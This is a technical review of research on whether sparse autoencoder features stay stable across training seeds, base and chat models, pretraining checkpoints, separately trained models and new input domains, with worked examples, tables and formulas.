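Brzozowski and Chung (2026), who also developed the competing method of aligned training, argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that this agreement comes from the starting point. In the published procedure, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so each feature starts as one of the cluster centres. All runs use the same centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. The archetypal SAEs therefore only have to avoid drifting apart during training, while ordinary TopK SAEs start from different random directions and have to converge.

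Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (runs that start far apart moving closer together). To test for stabilisation, they gave archetypal SAEs for Pythia-160M different random values of $W$ in each run. The average similarity between two runs rose from about 0.12 to 0.65 over 50 million tokens. It reached 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

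In a second experiment, they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the cluster centres as a starting point. This table shows the average similarity of matched features and $R^2$, the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs:

| SAE type | Starting directions | DINOv2 similarity | DINOv2 $R^2$ | Pythia-160M similarity | Pythia-160M $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | random | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
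| Archetypal | cluster centres | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| TopK | cluster centres | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Given the same starting point as the archetypal SAE, the ordinary SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations better. This is strong evidence that the archetypal constraint wasn't responsible for the agreement in these tests. But the tests covered only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with no search for better training settings. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

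Brzozowski and Chung also argue that cosine similarity can be too high when all activations share a large average. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Subtracting the average reduced the mean similarity between DINOv2's cluster centres from 0.30 to about zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

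Starting SAEs from the same seed can affect other comparisons too. Paulo and Belrose's concern about matches between layers of Gemma 2 applies to all of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for those models, because all of its SAEs started from one seed.

A shared start can directly produce matches only if features stay fairly close to where they began. If a feature in each of two SAEs ends training with a cosine similarity of $c$ to their common starting direction, and their remaining components are unrelated, then their similarity to each other is about $c^2$. This exceeds 0.7 only if $c$ is above 0.84, meaning both features stayed within about 33 degrees of their starting direction. A shared start can also produce matches indirectly, by leading both runs to the same local optimum.

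Some of the matches across layers are probably real, because each layer of a language model adds to the activation from the layer before. To test whether the shared initialization also influenced the matches, one could count how many matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. If the SAEs had started from unrelated weights, only about one feature would do so by chance, whatever the dictionary's size. A count in the thousands would mean the shared initialization had an influence. Retraining one of the SAEs with a new seed would show how many matches survive without it.

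According to Brzozowski and Chung, Fel and colleagues changed the order of the data between runs but kept the same starting dictionary, the reverse of most seed experiments. A team retraining a dictionary from scratch would normally change both.

### Closer to the model, or only to each other?

Researchers who only need to work with the same features can share one dictionary, so training dictionaries to make more features reappear is worth the effort mainly if it also brings the features closer to what the model uses.

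In artificial data that Marks and colleagues built from 512 known features, the more similar a learned feature was across two runs, the more it tended to resemble a true feature (a correlation of 0.625). But about 15 features in each SAE, which rarely fired, matched closely across runs and resembled no true feature. Mutual regularisation removed them and recovered more of the true features. But much of the benefit may have come from restarting bad runs, since restarts alone brought the reconstruction error within 2.4% of the full method's.

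Evidence from real models is harder to interpret. Fel and colleagues compared feature directions with the directions that an image model's final layer uses to recognise each class of object. For ResNet-50, the average similarity between each class direction and its closest feature was 0.61 with archetypal SAEs and 0.31 with TopK SAEs. They also made collages of four objects and tested whether single features could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% to about 94%. This gain is substantial because always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on how many kinds of object a collection contained.

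These results don't depend on agreement between runs, so Brzozowski and Chung's criticism doesn't refute them. But Fel and colleagues did not compare archetypal SAEs with TopK SAEs that started from the same cluster centres, so the starting point could explain part of these gains as well.

The evidence on aligned training comes from the benchmark on removing misleading cues. Aligned training beat ordinary training throughout on Pythia-160M. On Gemma 2 2B, it did slightly worse when SAEs used fewer than about 110 features per activation and better above that. The stability result for Gemma comes from SAEs that used only 20 features per activation, which is in the range where aligned training did slightly worse.

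A better test would compare a new method with ordinary SAEs and with a placebo, a set of ordinary SAEs that all start from the same random directions but are trained on the data in different orders. The shared start can raise agreement, but it contains no information about the model. Researchers would choose features from all three groups that fire equally often, then check how well the features' descriptions predict how turning each feature up or down changes the model's output on new text.

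If the new method's features give more accurate predictions than those of both other groups, they are probably closer to what the model uses. If the method's runs agree more than ordinary runs do but the predictions are no better, the method has mostly made every run produce the same arbitrary features.

An easier check is to apply the new method to an untrained GPT-2, where features from ordinary SAEs rarely reappear. If the new method's features reappeared there as often as in the trained model, little of the agreement would come from what GPT-2 had learned.

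## Do features survive when the model itself changes?

A dictionary trained on a base model can usually reconstruct the activations of the chat model made from it. But even when the reconstruction score is good, different features may fire on the same text. During the much longer pretraining run, most features seem to form early and persist, although their directions keep rotating. Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so researchers have to compare how features behave on the same text or learn a mapping between the models. These comparisons find real similarities, but they are more local than they first appeared.

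### Reusing a base model's dictionary

How much a successor's activations change depends on the training method. Tsatsos ran the same prompts through base models and their successors. The activations of distilled models had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the base model. In a preliminary check, the similarity was at least 0.9998 for models trained further by reinforcement learning alone, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples to copy. A change that small should make almost no difference to a dictionary.

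Chat models often differ more from their base models. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took three pairs of base and chat models and trained one SAE on each model, using the same general text. They then ran both SAEs from each pair on the chat model. "Prediction recovered" is the score that Ghosh and colleagues used, where 100% means no loss.

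| Chat model | Dictionary | Prediction recovered | Variance explained | Features per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | its own | 99.01% | 69% | 101 |
| Mistral-7B | base | 98.85% | 61% | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | its own | 95.75% | 76% | 27 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 97.64% | 59% | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B | its own | 99.40% | 79% | 60 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | 25.32% | −1,499% | 219 |

For Mistral-7B, the base dictionary recovered almost as much as the chat model's own. The scale makes both results look better, because 0% is the score of a model whose activations at that layer are all zero, which can hardly predict anything. The chat dictionary raised the model's prediction loss from 1.70 to 1.78, and the base dictionary raised it to 1.80. The base dictionary also left 39% of the variance unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat dictionary.

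For Qwen, the base dictionary preserved the model's predictions better than the chat model's own dictionary did, but explained much less of the variance. For Gemma, the base dictionary failed on both measures. Its negative score for explained variance means that the rebuilt activations were further from the real ones than a constant average would have been. It probably failed because this chat model's weights differ unusually much from those of its base model.

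These figures exclude fewer than 1% of activations, mostly very large ones at line breaks and at the marker that opens a text. When Kissane and colleagues put them back, the base dictionary explained only 32% of the variance in the Mistral chat model. Training it further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations raised this to 65%, close to the 69% explained by a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million. The team didn't check how interpretable the repaired features were, so a label such as "legal citation" would need checking again.

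Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, looked at individual features as well as reconstruction. They applied dictionaries trained on the base models to a version of Mistral-7B trained further on mathematics, and to a version of Gemma 2B trained further on instructions and then on Python code. For about 1,000 features in each model, they correlated each feature's values on the same text before and after the further training.

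| | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained in the base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained in the successor | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Average correlation of a feature's values | 0.96 | 0.39 |

In Mistral, reconstruction became noticeably worse although the features fired almost exactly as before. In Gemma, reconstruction collapsed, but about 10% of the features still had a correlation above 0.8. The reconstruction score therefore understated how stable some features were in both models. However, the tests used the kind of text the dictionaries were trained on, not mathematics or code, where the further training probably changed the models most.

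### Good reconstruction, different features

Reconstruction can also make features look more stable than they are. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained base dictionaries at three depths in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 or 3, so most of the increase came from the new text. The Qwen models showed almost no increase, which the team attributes to the many conversations in Qwen's base training data.

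The team then gave each base model and its chat version the same web text. On roughly 13% to 17% of tokens, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For each of these tokens, the team divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one. This overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. Each activation uses 100 features, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The dictionary could still describe the chat activations, because its reconstructions were closer to them than the base model's activations were.

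A dictionary can reconstruct activations well in both the base and chat models even when its features change between them. In an invented example, a dictionary has two perpendicular features, "legal citation" and "legal disclaimer". On the text "347 U.S. 483", the base model's activation consists of 8 units of the first and 1 of the second, while the chat model's consists of 2 units of the first and 7 of the second. The dictionary reconstructs both activations exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero, even though the citation feature is three quarters weaker in the chat model. Reconstruction error measures the difference between each activation and its own reconstruction, so it doesn't measure how much a feature's value changes between models.

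Such a change has two possible explanations. The chat model may have learned to associate citations with disclaimers, so that an old feature now fires in a new situation. Galichin and colleagues favour this explanation and call the change feature drift. Alternatively, the chat model may represent only the citation, but in a direction that has turned towards the old disclaimer feature. The old dictionary can describe that direction only as a mixture of the citation and disclaimer features.

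*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that if the dictionary stays fixed, any change in its output comes from a change in the model's representation. That is right, but it doesn't show which of these changes took place. To find out, a researcher could train a new dictionary on the chat model and check whether one of its features fires on the same citations as before.

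Some of the low overlap may also come from how an SAE selects features. In a TopK SAE with $k = 100$, a slight change in the activation can swap the features ranked 100th and 101st. This lowers the overlap as much as losing the strongest feature would.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) suggests that such swaps are common. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with a penalty that kept its activations close to the original ones. Reconstruction stayed good, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, reached its maximum of 1.0, but feature overlap was only 0.67. An overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 is still well below 0.67, but it looks less dramatic against that figure than against a perfect 1. Without the penalty, the original dictionary stopped working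 on the fine-tuned model.

Training a model for a narrow skill may affect fewer features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of its SAE features.

Galichin and colleagues also looked for features related to refusing harmful requests, which chat models learn to do and base models do not. For the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they separately ranked the features by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 features were on both lists. Further tests indicated that the features on the chat model's list help produce refusals, while those on the base model's list have much less effect.

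Part of the mismatch may come from formatting, because the team took the chat model's activations at the end of its special chat markers and the base model's at a plain line break. Even so, someone who had chosen features on the base model would mostly have been watching the wrong ones in the chat model. Tsatsos found, however, that linear probes for harmful requests keep most of their accuracy in successor models.

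### Features that look new to the chat model

A base dictionary contains only features of the base model, so it can't show whether the chat model has gained any. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for both models together. It reads both models' activations for the same token and calculates a single list of feature values:

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}\,x^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{chat}}\,x^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

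It then rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}} \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{chat}} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature therefore has one value per token but two directions, $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$, which can differ in length. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, describe the usual way to tell which model a feature belongs to, the relative decoder norm:

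$$\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and one near 1 indicates a feature found only in the chat model. According to Galichin and colleagues, researchers have used crosscoders to find chat-specific features for using tools and for apologising.

But a shared feature can look new because of the sparsity penalty. Many crosscoders add $\lambda f\,(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$ to the loss for every feature. Suppose a concept contributes an amount $s$ to a model's activation, and the crosscoder rebuilds an amount $t$ of it. If no other feature overlaps with the concept, training minimises

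$$(s - t)^2 + \lambda t$$

The best choice is $t = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a concept that contributes 6 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model is reconstructed as 5 and 0. Its relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, so it looks new in the chat model even though the base model had a weak version of it.

The penalty also does not discourage splitting a shared feature in two. A shared feature with a value of 4 and a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of $4\lambda(1 + 1) = 8\lambda$. Two separate copies, one for each model, have the same total penalty, $4\lambda + 4\lambda$. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that copies should still be rare because they waste space in the dictionary. In their own crosscoders, they saw splitting only occasionally, among very active features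 whose copies fired slightly differently. A limit on the number of active features, as in TopK, would discourage splitting more directly, because two copies count twice toward the limit.

Feature drift can look like a new feature as well. Suppose a base model's apology feature fires only on apologies, and in the chat model the same direction also fires on harmful requests. A crosscoder feature has one value per token for both models, so it can't be zero in one and high in the other. The crosscoder therefore needs another feature for the harmful requests, with a length of zero in the base model. A researcher using the crosscoder would report a new feature, while one using the base model's dictionary would report that an old feature had drifted. So researchers disagree over whether fine-tuning creates features or reuses them partly because they use different tools.

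The choice of text also matters, because both models have to read the same tokens. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* avoided Gemma 2's official chat format because it often breaks the base model. The researchers suspected that some chat-specific features fire mostly on that format's special markers, and that their crosscoder therefore missed those features.

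Galichin and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on chat models explained about 9 percentage points more of the variance than base dictionaries did, so the chat models may have some new features. But the chat dictionaries were also trained on conversations instead of web text, and the change in text alone accounted for about 5 points of the explained variance that the base dictionaries lost.

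### When features form during pretraining

Pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, since it starts from random weights. Ge and colleagues used crosscoders to compare 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from random initialization to the final step (143,000). The length of a feature's vector at each checkpoint shows how strongly the model represents that feature. To check this, they trained linear probes to detect when each feature fires. The probes' error tended to be smaller at checkpoints where the feature's vector was longer (correlation −0.87).

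Some features were present in the initial random weights and mostly faded during training. Most others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through. Until then, the models mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. Simpler features tended to form first. Those that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

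Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so most features lasted for nearly all of the training after that step.

Directions also changed most early in training. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterward. It then turned slowly, and its final direction still resembled the one it had soon after step 1,000. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found an even earlier change in the weight matrix that turns a Pythia model's last activation into predictions. The matrix's main directions moved most between steps 128 and 512.

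A crosscoder may overstate how long features last, because it gives each feature a single value for all checkpoints and so favours features that fire on the same tokens throughout. To avoid this, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues trained a separate SAE at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026). They matched features one-to-one between neighbouring checkpoints and accepted a match if their values had a correlation of at least 0.5 on the same 20,000 tokens.

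They also found that features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. But far fewer features lasted. Among the features present at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter that fired most broadly survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter that fired most narrowly. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38% and 0.4%.

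Many of these losses may have come from the SAEs rather than the model. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on only about 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64), whereas Lim and colleagues found far fewer stable features after 50 million tokens than after 1 billion. A feature that fires often is also easier to find again when the dictionary is retrained, so broad features would seem to survive more often even if the model had kept every feature. The true survival rate probably lies between the two studies' results.

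About 50 features in each model persisted through most of the checkpoints after the random start. Removing all 51 from Pythia-160M raised the prediction loss by 0.90. Removing 49 comparable features that hadn't persisted raised it by 0.57, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

Nearly all the increase in loss in Pythia-160M came from removing 19 persistent features with no clear meaning, many of which fired on garbled characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing the other 32, which had clear descriptions, barely changed the loss. The persistent features that matter most for prediction are therefore not necessarily the easiest to interpret.

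### Meaning settles before direction

What a feature responds to seems to settle earlier than its direction. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of SAEs on successive checkpoints, starting each SAE from the trained weights of the previous one. This keeps the features in order, so feature 8,112 in one SAE corresponds to feature 8,112 in the next. In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens, such as "century", were present from the first checkpoint, while features for wider concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually.

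Many features' directions kept moving after the team judged that their meanings had become stable. Inheriting weights from the previous SAE should hold directions in place, so this is convincing evidence that they do move. The evidence that meanings stay constant is weaker, because the inherited weights would also help keep them constant.

Stecher and colleagues found the same order without passing weights from one SAE to the next. At step 1,000, the persistent features already had firing patterns similar to their final ones, but their directions were little closer to the final directions than random ones would be. When the researchers replaced the final directions in Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features. So a direction saved early in training would be useless later, even if the model had a feature for the same concept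 all along.

They predict, but have not tested, that fine-tuning also rotates the directions of these features while preserving what the features respond to. If they are right, some apparent feature drift in chat models is really a change of direction.

Features can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Bayazit and colleagues tested whether models choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the teachers near the desk are". Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, and stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. The team trained a crosscoder on the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and estimated how much each feature contributed to correct answers at each one.

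Early in training, the model relied on features for particular words and word pieces, such as "woman" or the ending "-ans". By the end, it relied more on grammatical features, such as those for nouns formed from verbs. One feature for prepositions had 99% of its total importance at the last checkpoint, long after accuracy had stopped rising. A feature that loses importance in this test may still be in the model and matter for other tasks.

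In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features shared between languages replaced several features that had served a single language. Between 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, the languages written in Latin script came to share more of their ten most important features. Accuracy hardly changed over the same period, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that the features had changed.

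### Models trained separately

Features are harder to compare between two models trained from scratch than between checkpoints of one model, because the two models don't descend from the same weights and may have different numbers of values in each activation. Bricken and colleagues compared such models by correlating feature values on the same text, but only in tiny models.

Results from larger models suggest that some structure recurs. Lim and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that SAE feature spaces recur across language models, especially in the middle layers, and Son and colleagues (2025), who found shared representations in models of different sizes. A feature space can recur even if individual features do not. For example, two models might both have features for court cases that lie closer to features for statutes than to features for recipes, even though one model's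 dictionary has a single feature for citations and the other's has three.

Researchers can also translate between two models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned an affine map, which predicts one model's activation from the other's:

$$x^{\text{large}} \approx A\,x^{\text{small}} + c$$

Here $A$ is a table of weights and $c$ is a constant offset. A feature with direction $d$ in the small model should have direction $Ad$ in the large one. For example, if $A$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 2, 0), a feature that points along the first axis in the small model should point along the second axis in the large one.

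Chen and colleagues transferred whole SAEs from smaller to larger models in this way and concluded that the models learn highly similar representation spaces. Starting from a translated SAE could halve the compute needed to train one on the larger model. However, the translated SAE still needed further training, and some types of feature transferred differently from others.

Lim and colleagues' classifier, which predicts whether a feature is stable across seeds, provides a less direct comparison. Trained on Pythia-70m, it did worse than guessing on GPT-2, with an AUC of 0.41. One of its six measurements varied 142 times as widely in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m and outweighed the others. Rescaling the measurements to GPT-2's range raised the AUC to 0.77, close to the 0.82 of a classifier trained on GPT-2 itself. Stable features in the two models evidently have similar properties, but they may not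 represent the same concepts.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. Gröger and colleagues re-examined it in 2026 using scores calibrated to account for how similar two models would look by chance. According to Lim and colleagues, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared after calibration, but agreement about local neighbourhoods remained.

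CKA, one such global measure, shows why calibration matters. Suppose the activations of two models are pure noise and have nothing to do with each other. If we compare $n$ texts and each activation contains $d$ numbers, the expected CKA in its basic linear form is about

$$\frac{d}{n + d}$$

With 1,000 texts, this gives 0.43 for activations of 768 numbers and 0.80 for activations of 4,096. Larger models would therefore seem to converge even if they had nothing in common. Real activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so their chance level is lower, but it can still rise with model size.

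Local agreement means that the texts closest to a given text in one model also tend to be closest to it in the other. Both models might place "347 U.S. 483" among other court citations, but disagree about whether citations as a group are closer to academic references or to telephone numbers. Grouping the citations together would be enough for both models to have a feature for legal citations. But as Lim and colleagues point out, these neighbourhoods consist of inputs, not dictionary features, so local agreement doesn't guarantee that SAEs trained separately on the two models would find the same feature.

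## Do features still work on inputs from another domain?

Some features still work in a new domain, but their performance on familiar inputs is a poor predictor of which ones will. Even if the model and the dictionary stay fixed, a feature may stop firing on its concept when the inputs change, and the dictionary may reconstruct the new activations badly. In language models, features that detect a concept well in one dataset have ranged from almost useless to better than linear probes in another. Researchers can improve a dictionary's reconstruction of unfamiliar inputs within seconds, but this doesn't change which inputs make the features fire.

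### When new inputs use other directions

Training fits a dictionary to the directions that a model's activations take on the training text. The same model's activations may take different directions on other text. Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries, for example, reconstructed chat conversations less well than web text even in the base model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text explained 15% to 20% more of the variance on such text than general-purpose SAEs did.

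Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain this loss geometrically. (They are a different team from the Lim and colleagues who studied neighbour crowding.) A model's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. To find them, the team averages the products of the activation's numbers over many inputs:

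$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[h h^\top\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation. The $r$ strongest directions of $M$ span the active subspace, the part of activation space that the model mainly uses on those inputs. The team also finds the $r$ directions along which the dictionary's features are most concentrated. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the two subspaces:

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

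The matrix $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ moves any activation to the nearest point in the new inputs' active subspace, and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ does the same for the dictionary's subspace. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero if the two subspaces are the same.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and $r = 1$, so both subspaces are lines. If the lines are 30 degrees apart, the gap is $\sqrt{2} \times \sin 30° = 0.71$. On the new inputs, the activations have an average squared length of 9 along their main direction and 1 across it. Keeping only the part along the main direction loses 1. Keeping only the part along the dictionary's line loses $9 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.75 = 3$, so the misalignment increases the loss by 2.

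Lim, Kim and colleagues proved two bounds. First, if the dictionary covers the active subspace of its training data, the gap can grow at most in proportion to the change in $M$. This limit is looser when the weakest direction inside the training subspace is barely stronger than the strongest one outside it, because a small change in the inputs can then swap them. Second, the extra loss from projecting activations onto the dictionary's subspace instead of the best one lies between two fixed multiples of the squared gap, so any misalignment adds some loss.

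These bounds apply only to the dictionary's $r$ main directions. The team's GPT-2 dictionaries have 24,576 features for 768-dimensional activations, and that many features can normally reach every direction to some extent. The gap therefore measures where a dictionary is concentrated, not what it can express.

### Repairing the dictionary

To repair a dictionary, Lim, Kim and colleagues collect about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new domain and proceed as follows:

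1. They calculate the active subspace of the new activations.
2. They rotate the dictionary's main directions into that subspace, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least.
3. They refit the decoder by regression, so that the existing feature values rebuild the new activations as well as possible. Penalties keep the refitted directions close to the subspace and to their rotated positions.
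4. They blend the rotated and refitted dictionaries, using held-out activations to choose the proportions.

The repair leaves the encoder unchanged, so every feature fires on the same tokens as before, with the same strength. It takes half a second for GPT-2.

The clearest test used a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a block of neurons' output from the block's input. The test inputs came from HaluEval, a collection of prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. The ablation score measures how much removing the 32 most important features reduces the model's support for its answer, and higher is better. The reconstruction penalty is the change in prediction loss when the transcoder's output replaces the block's real output.

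| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Ablation score | Reconstruction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.047 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 | not reported |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

A gap of 7.63 is equivalent to having 29 of the dictionary's main directions perpendicular to the active subspace and the rest inside it. Rotation closes this gap completely but makes the ablation score much worse. It moves all the features together, so a feature's new direction may not suit the values the encoder gives that feature. Refitting without rotation leaves most of the gap but removes most of the reconstruction penalty. The gap can therefore be only part of the explanation, although the best result needed both rotation and refitting.

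The size of the benefit varies too. On Llama 3.1 8B, the repair raised the ablation score only from 0.789 to 0.794 and lowered the penalty from 0.065 to 0.060. The hardest kind of text also varies. The unchanged GPT-2 transcoder did worst on HaluEval (0.74, against just over 1 on recent web pages and financial filings), while an unchanged SAE for GPT-2 did best on HaluEval (1.13) and worst on financial filings (0.67).

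The repair can also change what a feature appears to do. On a prompt that leads GPT-2 to predict "American", the team added up the effects of three features on nationality words, relative to other words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 with the repaired one, although the features had the same values in both cases. If the "legal citation" feature is zero on German citations, it will still be zero after the repair.

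### Features that miss their own concept

A feature can miss examples of its concept even without a change of domain. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those on which a feature fires, then counted how often the feature fired on them. They tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with highly accurate descriptions, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts. Poorly written texts do not explain the misses, because people judged 79% of a sample of missed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples.

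The 6% figure covers only features that fired fairly often and needed little context, about a fifth of those sampled. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one. For example, a "legal citation" feature might not fire on Supreme Court cases because a separate feature fires instead. A researcher who reads only the texts on which a feature fires won't notice the cases it misses, and a new domain may consist largely of such cases.

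*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on English and didn't fire on French at all. The feature's description was too broad because it mentioned living rooms but didn't specify a language.

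The same paper tested classifiers that use several features at once. The researchers changed the inputs of eight tasks, for example by translating them, altering names or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations usually did better on the changed inputs than a probe on SAE features. To check whether the SAE probes had relied on accidental patterns in the training examples, the researchers asked a language model which features looked irrelevant to the task and removed those. Keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUC by 0.052 on one task and 0.024 on the "living room" task, far less than the change of inputs had lowered it. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant features that stopped working.

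### Can the model answer the question?

Translation changes the words but leaves the concept intact. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose a concept that takes a different form in each domain, namely whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They looked for SAE features in a chat version of Gemma 2 that predicted this on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They then tested the best features on four other datasets, with these results at the later of two layers:

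- On a second set of questions about passages, some of the best features matched a linear probe.
- On equations, where some examples contain an undefined variable, several features and the probe did well.
- On questions about the age of a named person, who might or might not be famous, a few features did considerably better than the probe.
- On yes-or-no questions about passages, the features did badly.

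On SQuAD, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%. On inputs from other domains, Heindrich and colleagues found that the features ranged from almost random to better than the probes. It was hard to predict from the SQuAD results which features would transfer.

The features selected at the earlier layer transferred worse, but other features at that layer worked well for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities. The search on SQuAD had therefore missed useful features in the dictionary. Combining more features helped on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single feature elsewhere. Choosing features on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD made transfer worse, perhaps because all the unanswerable examples in that set paired a question with the wrong passage.

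The concept of "answerable" may explain some of this failure. To judge whether it can give Gerard Butler's age, a model needs to recognise the name, whereas for a SQuAD question it needs to compare the question with a passage. A model could handle these two tasks separately, in which case it would have no single "answerable" feature for an SAE to find. Poor transfer would then show that the researchers' label covers several things, not that the SAE's dictionary is defective.

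Linear probes can fail for a similar reason. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes lost accuracy on new datasets, especially those with long answers, but probes trained on those datasets did well. The activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed.

How different the new inputs look doesn't reliably predict whether a feature will work on them either. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a probe for true answers to medical questions largely kept working when the register changed (how formal or technical the language is). The probe failed between two collections of exam questions, although one might have expected that change to be easier.

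### New combinations of familiar concepts

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines known concepts in a new way. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs and linear probes both fail on such inputs. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so a rule that separates the familiar combinations can misclassify a new one.

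Suppose "legal citation" has the direction (0, 1), "English" has (1, 0) and "email" has (−0.6, −0.8). A probe for legal citations learns from two examples:

- an English citation, with activation (1, 1)
- an English email without a citation, with activation (0.4, −0.8).

A citation in a German email combines "legal citation" with "email", so its activation is (−0.6, 0.2). This is closer to the English email than to the English citation, so a probe with its boundary halfway between those two examples will miss the citation. But the citation can still be recovered from the activation, because "legal citation" and "email" are the only pair of the three concepts that can produce (−0.6, 0.2) with positive values. A method that used all three directions and searched for the right pair would find it.

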